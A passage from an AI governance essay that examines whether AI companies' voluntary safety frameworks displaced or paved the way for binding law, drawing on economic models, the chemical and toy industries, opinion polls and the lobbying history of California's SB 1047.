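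In February 2026, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* who had written a post defending RSPs said that the case for them had always depended on their becoming regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely". Another commenter was puzzled by such claims, because the EU's Code of Practice already called on companies to go ahead with a model only if they determined that its systemic risks were acceptable, and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required developers to follow their own frameworks. Both commenters can be right if they mean different things by regulation. The new laws make companies answerable for their frameworks but mostly let the companies decide which risks are acceptable.

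Christiano answered the charge of substitution by arguing that, where people proposed voluntary RSPs, the likely alternative was less action. Some critics instead compare the commitments with what AI safety advocates would otherwise have done with their time. One commenter on Karnofsky's retrospective recalled that around 2023 some advocates, himself included, wanted to press policymakers for direct limits, such as caps on the computing power used to train a model. Most of the community's resources went instead into building tests and commitments. He guessed that about 60 percent of its talent and funding had moved to that work, though another commenter thought he was overstating the shift.

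If he is even roughly right, the commitments may have displaced campaigns for laws that nobody ever drafted, and voting records and lobbying letters would not show this. A defender of RSPs replied that political support for slowing AI down had fallen well short of his hopes, and that this was even stronger evidence against the movement for an immediate pause. The weak support does suggest that direct campaigning would have been hard. But people also campaign to try to create support, so we can't infer from its absence in 2026 what three years of a different campaign would have achieved.

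### Who writes the terms

The charge of industry capture also came from outside the AI safety community. Amba Kak, who directs a research group that studies the industry, saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation" at the Bletchley summit, according to AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*. She warned that wanting regulation was not enough, because if the industry set the tone, the regulation would further entrench the industry's interests.

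Rules can serve large companies by being weak, or by being so expensive that small rivals cannot comply. A duty to run elaborate tests could be too expensive for small rivals. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because its duty to publish a framework applies to large frontier developers, so regulatory capture in California would more likely take the form of a weak law.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the argument about weak terms in July 2024. They predicted that RSPs "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, treats this prediction as borne out by later events. Hermle and Leicht reasoned that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing providers who pay for it will not tolerate a safety policy that threatens their returns. In their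 view, even a company whose leaders care about safety has to keep those backers or fall behind.

Hermle and Leicht thought that codifying responsible scaling policies (RSPs) would not solve the problem. To make an RSP binding, a legislature must give someone the power to check compliance and stop a launch, which is the hard part of any safety law. Starting from an RSP saves legislators little of that work and gives them an outline of what the companies would like the law to contain. The companies have reason to propose duties they can evade or that suit their technical strengths. Hermle and Leicht also saw little need to win the companies over, since democracies do not usually seek an industry's consent before regulating it.

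This understates outsiders' role. METR, a nonprofit, wrote the general proposal and expected outsiders to seek higher safety standards than developers had set for themselves. Industry support is also harder to do without than Hermle and Leicht suggest. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks broken safety promises, is critical of the companies, but she concedes that legislators had to build on the industry's approach to get anything passed.

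She also reports Dean Ball's view that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't think the job must therefore fall to the companies. In American accounting, an independent nonprofit with technical expertise writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Nothing equivalent exists for frontier AI, so her argument concerns what legislators could build and doesn't show that California had better standards available in 2025.

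The companies also influence the facts on which a law would depend. Under a typical framework, the developer chooses the tripwire capability, designs the test and interprets the result. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay pointed out in 2023 that a company that has just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon has a strong incentive to decide that its model is not at ASL-3 yet.

Karnofsky later described much the same pressure from inside Anthropic. He said the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher), though he did not believe the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. Anthropic gave this pressure as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

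An if-then commitment is worth having because it requires a company to give something up when its model reaches the tripwire, but the more the company must give up, the more it gains by finding that the model has not reached it. Companies do not always act on this incentive, since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without proof that they were necessary. Still, a law with the same structure would create the same incentive unless someone other than the developer judged the tests. While developers judge them, legislators waiting for evidence of danger depend on the companies to report it.

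### Why the charges can come apart

Safety-washing, substitution and capture can each occur without the others, though critics tend to present them as parts of one strategy. A company that fully intends to stop at its tripwire makes a more believable promise, which gives legislators a better reason not to act. The British technology ministry could answer a question about mandatory rules by pointing to the Seoul agreements whether or not the sixteen companies meant what they had signed. Evidence that Amodei or Christiano sincerely wanted regulation therefore does not rebut the charge of substitution.

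An insincere promise can also help to produce a law. Legislators could take a framework that a company published purely for show, add penalties and require the company to comply. That outcome would support the stepping-stone claim even though the framework began as safety-washing. Much would depend on the wording, because a vague promise can work for show but is nearly useless as a statute. A company that does not mean its promise therefore takes a risk if it words it precisely.

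The charge of substitution, that voluntary commitments kept law away, conflicts more directly with the charge of capture, that developers shaped the law that passed. If developers shaped SB 53, their promises did not prevent all legislation in California. Both charges can hold if a weak law took the place of a stronger one. To show that this happened, a critic needs to identify a stronger law that could plausibly have passed, and SB 1047 is the obvious candidate.

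Hermle and Leicht's prediction also complicates the claim that the commitments substituted for law. A commitment can hold off regulation only while people believe in it. When a company publicly abandons one, it gives its critics a new argument for law, and Gallagher uses Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as one. Promises that collapse quickly may therefore delay regulation less than promises that companies mostly keep.

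### Signs that promises displaced law

If the companies' commitments served as a substitute for law, opponents of particular bills should have cited them as a reason to reject those bills. A lobbying letter that does so is weak evidence, because companies use every argument they have. The evidence would be stronger if an undecided legislator gave the commitments as a reason for voting against a bill, or a governor gave them as a reason for a veto.

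If the commitments were a substitute for law, we would also expect officials to have given them as a reason to delay regulation. The best example would be a government that announced a bill and then shelved it, citing the companies' promises.

If companies made promises to keep law away, they should weaken them once the threat of law recedes. Hermle and Leicht also expected companies to weaken their promises, but for commercial reasons that could apply at any time, so the timing helps distinguish the two explanations. In February 2026, less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause. According to GovAI, its main justification was that slowing down alone would let less responsible developers take the lead. California's threat had by then become law, so the timing there fits commercial pressure better than a bargain to avoid regulation.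 The federal evidence is less clear, because Anthropic saw little movement toward a safety law in Washington and so had little reason to fear one.

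## What other industries show about self-regulation and law

Economists studied why companies restrain themselves long before AI safety frameworks existed, and much of this work is about pollution. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can use voluntary restraint to head off a law.

Maxwell and colleagues model the decision to campaign for regulation like a new competitor's decision to enter a market. People who would benefit from regulation must organise, learn about the issue and lobby for it, and they will do so only if they expect the law to be worth the effort. An established company might keep a competitor out by making entry look unprofitable, for instance by building enough factories to win a price war. A company facing a campaign for regulation makes a voluntary improvement instead. The advocates keep that improvement whether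 or not they campaign, so a law would add less to what they already have. Once the improvement is large enough that campaigning is no longer worth the effort, the company has no reason to concede more.

### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a safety law is worth 60 to its advocates, and a campaign for it costs them 20 and succeeds half the time. The campaign brings in 30 on average, which is 10 more than it costs, so the advocates run it.

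Now suppose the companies make a voluntary commitment worth 25. A law would replace it, adding only 35. Half of 35 is 17.5, less than the campaign costs, so nobody campaigns. The companies have avoided a law, but the advocates now have 25 instead of the 10 they expected from campaigning. If the companies knew these numbers, they would offer just over 20, enough to stop the campaign.

Under the stepping-stone claim, the commitment also makes a law easier to pass by showing that the rules are workable. With the other assumptions unchanged, this might raise the chance of success to 70 percent. The expected gain would then be 24.5, and the campaign would go ahead. The companies would have to offer more than 31 to stop it. A company that only wanted to avoid a law should therefore prefer promises that please advocates but are hard to turn into a statute.

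The substitute claim is most worrying when the promise is unreliable. If there is a 70 percent chance that the companies drop the commitment, it is worth only 7.5 to advocates, less than the 10 they gave up by not campaigning. For advocates to accept such a promise and end up worse off, they must have overestimated it, since otherwise they would have campaigned. They must also be slow to recover when it fails, because if they could restart the same campaign immediately, waiting would still be worth 14.5 to them.

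Even advocates who know the companies' promise is probably worthless can lose if legislators believe it. Suppose that belief lowers the campaign's chance of success to 30 percent. The expected gain is then 15.75, which is too little to justify campaigning.

| Situation | Chance of success | What a law would add | Expected gain, before the cost of 20 | Campaign? | Advocates' average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
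| No commitment | 50% | 60 | 30 | Yes | 10 |
| Reliable commitment worth 25 | 50% | 35 | 17.5 | No | 25 |
| The same commitment also makes a law easier to pass | 70% | 35 | 24.5 | Yes | 29.5 |
| Unreliable commitment, and advocates know it | 50% | 52.5 | 26.25 | Yes | 13.75 |
| Unreliable commitment, but advocates trust it | 50% | 35, as they see it | 17.5, as they see it | No | 7.5 |
| Unreliable commitment that only legislators trust | 30% | 52.5 | 15.75 | No | 7.5 |

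*The last two rows assume that advocates cannot restart the campaign.*

The second row matters for the dispute about AI because a critic could prove that the frameworks displaced a law without proving that they did any harm. But the figures cover only the people who pay for the campaign. Someone who values the law and the commitment just as highly, but leaves the lobbying to others, gets 25 from the reliable commitment and would have expected 30 from the campaign. Companies can therefore satisfy the advocates and still leave everyone else worse off. This is a concern with catastrophic risks, which fall on the whole public while a small number of organisations do most of the lobbying.

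Maxwell and colleagues also tested part of their theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when membership grew. This is good evidence that companies respond to political pressure, but weaker evidence that their response prevented any laws. Growing membership may also have meant more boycotts and more customers who cared about pollution.

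### When the threat of a law is weak

A government can also negotiate a voluntary agreement with companies while keeping legislation in reserve. Segerson and Miceli modelled this arrangement in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), they concluded that whether it is good or bad for the environment depends on how likely legislation is and who has more bargaining power.

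Suppose a law would cost a company $40 million. If the company thinks the law has an even chance of passing, it will accept an agreement that costs it up to $20 million. If it puts the chance at 10 percent, it will accept only $4 million. The more bargaining power the government has, the closer it can push the company to that limit. The agreement may still be better than the law if it lets companies find cheaper ways to reduce the harm. Officials may also prefer it because it spares them the work of legislating.

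The Seoul commitments fit this model better than Anthropic's original policy does, because two governments announced them and sixteen companies signed. Under this model, the British technology ministry seems to have made a mistake by refusing to say when it would make such promises mandatory. A company that expects no law has little reason to promise much, or to keep a promise once it becomes expensive.

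But companies also regulate themselves for reasons other than avoiding laws. Innes and Sam (2008) list several for voluntary pollution cuts, including avoiding boycotts, future liability and frequent inspections. A company may even want its cuts to lead to a stricter standard, because the standard would raise its rivals' costs. This is close to Hubinger's argument that responsible developers would want a law to bind reckless ones. We therefore can't tell from a voluntary action alone whether a company is trying to prevent a law or get it passed.

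### Whether modest promises reduce demand for regulation

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tests the models' assumption that a voluntary programme makes people less interested in a law. It reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that call for environmental regulation. The conservation group Audubon helped the researchers reach the activists. The experiments examined how each group responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes, and whether the response changed when every company in the industry had joined.

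Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when the whole industry took part.

The best evidence from outside AI for the substitute claim comes from Malhotra and colleagues, who found that companies' promises can reduce demand for regulation that goes beyond them, both among officials and among the voters and activists who put pressure on them. In an experiment, researchers can change what people learn about a company's promise and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with the history of a real bill. The result for officials matters most, because Karnofsky's answer to critics assumed that legislators with strong political support would treat the industry's promises as a minimum.

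Still, an official answering a survey isn't voting on a real bill or facing pressure from a governor or lobbyists. This kind of experiment also measures an immediate reaction, while the stepping-stone argument depends on slower effects, such as regulators learning which tests work or companies dropping their opposition because they already comply. A voluntary commitment could reduce support for a law at first and still make the law easier to write a few years later.

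The condition about the whole industry also doesn't fit the AI case well. Several companies that signed at Seoul had not published a framework by the end of 2025, and many of the published frameworks fell short of a full if-then commitment. These gaps should have made the promises less effective at holding off a law. California's legislators cited uneven reporting by developers as a reason to pass SB 53, as we would expect if gaps in a voluntary programme sustain demand for regulation.

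### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The disaster badly damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1988 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

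Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known test of the programme in 2000. They used reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare chemical plants whose owners had joined with plants whose owners had not. They judged each plant against the releases expected for its size and type of business, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. Companies with worse records were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than other companies, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly.

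King and Lenox blamed the lack of explicit penalties. A company could join, share in the industry's better reputation and leave the expensive work to others. In two papers published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that participating companies' plants polluted more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an accident costs the company a lot of money, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Under their frameworks, AI developers may likewise take more care over failures that would hurt them than over risks that fall mainly on other people.

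Responsible Care did not prevent new laws. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 and told federal agencies to write rules on preventing chemical accidents, which the agencies issued over the next six years. But it is hard to say how much the programme influenced those rules. Legislators would have remembered Bhopal without it, and the agencies could also draw on safety guidance from engineers and the oil industry.

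Responsible Care's legal legacy is clearer on security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people worried that terrorists would target chemical plants, and in 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, added a security code to Responsible Care. That July a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill by Senator Jon Corzine that would have pushed high-risk plants to use safer chemicals and processes where practicable. The industry lobbied against the bill, and it never became law. In 2003 Congress's audit office reported that voluntary initiatives were under way but that nobody knew how well prepared the plants were.

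Congress finally passed a chemical security law in 2006, by which time the association supported federal legislation. The law let the Department of Homeland Security accept private security programmes that met its requirements. It also barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure. Companies therefore had to meet a binding standard but kept much of their freedom to choose how.

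Both sides of the AI dispute could cite this history. The association had a working programme, came to support a law, and got one that could give its members credit for what they were already doing. But the law came four years after a stricter bill failed, and it left out what the industry had most disliked. The security code shouldn't be credited with that defeat, because companies would probably have fought a bill that affected their choice of chemicals even without a code.

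### How a voluntary toy standard became law

In the United States, a voluntary standard for toy safety became law almost word for word. ASTM, a private standards organisation, first published the standard, F963, in 1986. It covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and toxic materials. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many of them made in China, because of lead paint and loose magnets. The next year Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which made F963 a mandatory federal standard from February 2009. The act also required independent laboratories to test children's products.

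This is close to what the designers of if-then commitments hoped for. When the recalls created demand for a law, Congress had a tested standard ready and didn't need to decide how strong a toy's eyes should be. To keep the rules from going out of date, the act also makes each ASTM revision of the standard mandatory unless the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission finds that it doesn't improve safety. A private body whose members include manufacturers therefore still writes much of the law, but a public agency can reject the changes.

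Toys had a voluntary standard, F963, for 22 years before Congress made it binding, partly because federal law favoured voluntary standards. Since 1981, Congress has required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on a voluntary standard as a substitute for writing its own whenever the voluntary one would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply with it. F963 probably made the 2008 act easier to write, but it took a scandal to get the act passed.

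Examples like this also don't show how often voluntary standards become law, because people remember the ones that did. Green (2016), in *Blurred Lines*, looked more systematically at one field, carbon offsets, in which companies pay for emission cuts elsewhere to make up for their own. She found many cases in which governments had used private standards, but mostly for voluntary purposes and not to decide whether companies had complied with a law. If AI follows the same pattern, we should expect governments to refer to company frameworks much more often than they require companies to follow them.

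### What surveys show about AI

Searches turned up no survey experiment that tests whether learning about AI companies' voluntary commitments changes people's support for regulation. Researchers could run one fairly easily by describing the Seoul commitments to only half of a sample, then asking everyone whether they want a law. The available surveys can show what people prefer, but not how the commitments affected those preferences.

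In the closest experiment, published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international.

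People preferred government control to company control by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 points for safety over innovation. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference. People in all seven countries supported regulating AI, and even the less popular features got average ratings above the middle of the scale. Many people would therefore accept company-led regulation if governments offered it, so voluntary promises could displace a law.

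American polls with more direct questions show much larger gaps. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and a question that simply contrasts "required" with "voluntary" probably produces a larger gap than a choice between whole proposals would. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 percent of American adults thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 33 percent said they didn't know enough to judge.

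Suspicion on that scale should make promises less effective at reducing public demand for a law. But a promise could still reduce that demand by making the technology seem less dangerous, even if people don't trust the company. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of regulation. The link with support for stronger regulation disappeared once the analysis accounted for how risky people thought AI was. Lundgren and Tallberg also found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation in an analysis that included perceived risk. Both results would make sense if trust reduced support for regulation mainly by making people less worried. But they are correlations, and being less worried about AI may instead lead people to trust its makers more.

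This is weak evidence about legislators, who follow AI bills more closely than most voters and hear from the companies directly. In Verasight's poll, 56 percent of adults said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety. Most of them probably haven't heard of a Responsible Scaling Policy either, so any effect the frameworks had on law more likely came through officials and advocates than through public opinion.

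### What makes AI different

Delay does more harm in AI than it did with toys. In the numerical illustration, advocates can recover from a broken promise if they can campaign again, but that assumes the law is still worth 60. If the delay reduces its value to 40, a second campaign brings in 20 on average and costs 20, so advocates gain nothing from it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of how activism, self-regulation and law interact, finds that self-regulation saves on administrative costs but leads to delays. Losing two years may be acceptable if it leads to a better rule about paint, but it is harder to accept for frontier AI, where a developer may release several generations of models in that time. That speed also strengthens METR's argument for trying procedures in company policies first.

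With so few frontier developers, it is easier for the whole industry to join a voluntary programme, and Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect on demand for regulation when the whole industry joined. A broken promise should also be easier to notice than it was among hundreds of chemical manufacturers. But one developer's withdrawal can undo the arrangement, since its rivals then have to choose between keeping their promises and protecting their market position. A dozen companies are also far too few for a study like King and Lenox's, which needed many plants inside and outside the programme.

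The biggest difference between Responsible Care and the AI commitments is how much outsiders can find out. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care because a 1986 federal law required plants to report their toxic releases to a public register. Binding regulation came first and made the voluntary programme testable. Frontier AI had no similar disclosure requirement when companies published their first frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to score companies on public information, so it could not distinguish a company that had done nothing from one that had kept its work private.

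This weakens the most reassuring result of the economic models, that advocates who drop a campaign in return for a promise are better off. That holds only if they know roughly what the promise is worth. Advocates and legislators depend on AI developers for most test results, so they are much more likely to misjudge a promise about AI than one about a chemical that anyone can measure at a factory's fence.

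## Did the commitments help defeat California's SB 1047?

SB 1047 is the best test of the claim that voluntary commitments substitute for binding regulation, because it was a demanding bill that needed only the governor's signature to become law. The California Assembly passed it 49 to 15, according to a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. A later release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives the Senate vote as 29 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

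Most legislators who voted evidently didn't think the companies' promises made a law unnecessary. If the commitments helped defeat the bill, they must have influenced Newsom or strengthened the campaign to persuade him to veto it.

### From responsible scaling to SB 1047

Wiener began with SB 294, an outline he published in September 2023 to collect comments before drafting a full bill. His office announced it in a press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, which METR cited that month as a discussion of responsible scaling. Under the outline, AI companies "would be required to practice responsible scaling". They would have to tell the state which risks they were testing for, how their tests would improve, what they would do about warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capabilities to a model.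 A reviewing body would assess these plans and carry out further audits as needed.

This is close to an RSP with a state reviewer added, because the bill's drafters had consulted the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation. The center's founder, Christiano, praised the outline in the press release, saying that California could hold companies accountable by requiring such policies "without meaningfully slowing down innovation".

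But the outline came before the company frameworks. The press release cites a 13 September TIME article about the bill, published six days before Anthropic's policy took effect. No major developer had published an if-then commitment by then, so Wiener wasn't copying one, although he may have known from his talks with industry that one was coming. The idea seems to have reached the legislature and the companies at about the same time, through some of the same people. California might therefore have considered a bill like SB 1047 even if no company had published a framework.

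The outline also complicates Christiano's observation that the likely alternative to voluntary RSPs was usually less action, because at least one California legislator was already working on a law, and Christiano had publicly supported it.

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its early versions required much more than a published policy. In a letter opposing the April version, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and nine other trade groups wrote that a developer had to meet all the bill's duties unless it could rule out, before training, that its model would have a "hazardous capability" or come close to having one. The developer had to certify this to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. Campos had criticised RSPs for not requiring developers to show that their models were safe, and this version went a long way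 towards requiring this.

Legislators later moved away from that approach. Amendments removed the exemption, placed the new division under a Board of Frontier Models and required third-party audits, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee.

### What the bill codified and what it added

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to expensively modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", publish it with limited redactions and follow it. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and safeguards, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.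 Stelling and colleagues later found the company frameworks too vague for such a check.

The protocol is recognisably a safety framework. Most of the bill's other duties went beyond what the companies had promised.

| | Company frameworks in mid-2024 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that choose to adopt one | Every developer of a model above the size and cost thresholds |
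| What triggers action | Capability levels that the company chooses | An "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage |
| What the developer must then do | Ranges from a promised pause to mitigations chosen case by case | Keep the model out of use, except for training, testing and legal compliance |
| Shutdown | Some companies promise to pause development | The developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls, and sets the conditions for doing so |
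| Outside checks | At the company's discretion | An independent audit every year from 2026 |
| Changes | The company may rewrite or withdraw its framework | The company may change its protocol if it publishes the new version within 30 days, but its duties under the law remain |
| Consequences of a breach | Mainly damage to its reputation | The attorney general can sue for damages, court orders and, in serious cases, penalties |

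The bill's trigger was "unreasonable" risk rather than a tripwire capability. That is closer to the ordinary risk management Campos had recommended, although the bill put no number on "unreasonable". The bill restricted the use and release of a dangerous model and otherwise required reasonable care. It did not require developers to stop training when a model became dangerous, so Anthropic's voluntary promise to pause scaling, as written, went further.

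The frameworks would also have affected how courts applied the law. When judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered whether the developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models. A weak protocol would have hurt a company's case if its rivals had strong ones, but if all the protocols were weak, each company could have cited the others in its defence.

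The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that just met the cost threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that ignored its protocol without causing harm was more likely to face a court order.

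Supporters described SB 1047 as codifying the voluntary commitments, which was true of the protocol but not of the whole bill. The bill would also have created a state board and required cloud computing companies to check the identities of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

### Anthropic's letters and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. It did not support the bill as written but promised to if the legislature made all the changes it listed. Anthropic compared the required protocols to its own RSP and to the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, an AI start-up, and noted that sixteen companies had promised similar policies at Seoul. After applying its RSP to two major product launches, it judged that such a policy was effective and that the burden was reasonable for a company that could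 afford to train a covered model.

The stepping-stone claim predicts testimony like this, but Anthropic drew another lesson from the same experience. Its leaders had spent months writing the RSP, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic reasoned that if the people who wrote the policy had struggled to apply it, a state agency would probably get the details wrong. It described such policies as "wet clay" and warned that strict rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

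Anthropic therefore asked for a law that would require companies to publish a protocol, but under which the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". The attorney general could act if a company failed to publish or implement its protocol, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a protocol's quality would matter only after a catastrophe, when a court would consider it in deciding whether the company was liable.

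Anthropic also raised more ordinary complaints in the letter. It wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove references to perjury, drop the rules on cloud customers and extend the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 72 hours to fifteen days.

The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had proposed.

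The division was gone, although some of its powers had moved to another agency. The state had much less power to punish a company before any harm occurred, and the quality of a company's protocol now counted in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. But the 72-hour deadline and the checks on cloud customers remained, and the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

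Anthropic's best argument for the bill was that the voluntary system had weaknesses. Some companies had no policy, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped any of them from making misleading statements about their policies or test results. The bill would require every covered developer to have a policy and be honest about it, which Anthropic called a "major improvement".

The amendments are the clearest sign that an if-then commitment affected SB 1047. Anthropic used its experience with its own voluntary policy, the RSP, to argue that the state shouldn't judge such policies in advance, and legislators partly accepted this argument. The changes weakened the bill but won it qualified support from a leading developer, which may have helped it pass the legislature. The RSP's influence is hard to isolate because Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want less enforcement, and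 many other critics wanted the same. But without an RSP, Anthropic would have had much less evidence for its claim that the state would get the details wrong.

### How opponents used voluntary commitments

Opponents hardly used the obvious argument that companies with safety frameworks already did what SB 1047 would require. In their May letter, SIIA and its allies argued almost the reverse, complaining that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments". They said it also went further than federal guidance and the laws of other countries.

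Karnofsky hoped that legislators with strong political support would treat the industry's commitments as a minimum. In that complaint, the trade groups used them as a benchmark for what was reasonable and objected that the bill went beyond them. But this was one sentence in a long letter, which was mostly about vague definitions, harsh penalties, liability for other people's misuse of a model and conflict with federal policy.

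OpenAI (2024) mentioned voluntary commitments twice in its letter of 21 August. It first listed the promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 among national and international efforts on AI safety. It then cited them as an existing federal effort, describing them as part of an executive order that it had "signed on to". The order came after the commitments, as OpenAI had explained earlier in the letter. Both mentions supported its main argument that the federal government was already dealing with the problem and states should leave it alone.

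OpenAI did not mention its Preparedness Framework, which was much closer to the bill's requirements than the White House promises were. The omission makes sense as a tactic, because Wiener could have replied that the bill only required OpenAI to do what its own framework described.

The California Chamber of Commerce came closest to offering voluntary commitments in place of the law. CalChamber (2024) wrote to Newsom on 6 September on behalf of fourteen business groups to ask for a veto. It told him that many of its members had actively supported the White House voluntary commitments "and others", and that it "would even support doing something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the following year. CalChamber repeated the offer after the veto, writing in *Artificial Intelligence* in February 2025 that it was open to supporting "voluntary commitments via an executive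 order or bill in 2025".

It is unclear what a bill of voluntary commitments would contain, since commitments that a law enforces are no longer voluntary. CalChamber may have meant a much weaker law. Either way, it asked the governor to reject a binding bill and suggested something less strict, offering its members' support for earlier promises as evidence of good faith.

SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (SIIA and CTA, 2024) made a related argument to Newsom. They said leading AI companies were working closely with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was developing tests and guidance, and called this "a sensible way to advance frontier model safety". The cooperation they described was voluntary, but they did not point to a particular promise.

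Members of Congress opposed the bill on different grounds. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill relied on guidance from industry and federal standards bodies "which does not yet exist". She also thought it neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed some of the August amendments but still opposed the bill. Neither letter mentioned the companies' commitments.

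Lofgren's argument nevertheless resembles METR's case for RSPs as a testbed. Both start from the premise that the science is immature, and Lofgren concluded that California should put its bill aside for further study. The argument for experimenting before legislating can therefore delay a law even when nobody mentions the experiments. But Lofgren didn't need the frameworks to reach her conclusion, and her case would have been even stronger if the field had been less developed.

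| Letter (2024) | Main objections | Use of voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|
| SIIA and nine other groups, 8 May | Vague duties, liability, open models, federal role | A benchmark that the bill exceeded |
| Lofgren, published by House Science Committee Democrats, 7 August | Immature science, open models, competitiveness | None |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Immature science, open models, federal role | None |
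| OpenAI, 21 August | Federal role, competitiveness | Two mentions, as evidence that Washington was acting |
| SIIA and CTA, 30 August | Liability, lack of standards, federal role | None by name, but cites companies' work with the federal institute |
| CalChamber, 6 September | Liability, open models, competitiveness, size threshold | Evidence of good faith, with an offer to support "something similar" |

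None of these six letters mentions a company's safety framework or the companies' pledge at Seoul. The only voluntary commitments opponents named were the White House ones, which companies made before any of the frameworks existed. The letters are therefore some evidence that voluntary promises in general helped the campaign against SB 1047, but almost none that if-then commitments did.

Other opponents gave similar reasons. Meta objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist" and to "unrealistic obligations" on providers of open models, as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers lengthy letters but said little in them about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

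Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, warned that SB 1047 would hinder investment and weaken American leadership. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and its co-signatories argued that a law should target people who misuse models and leave model development alone.

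### How supporters used them

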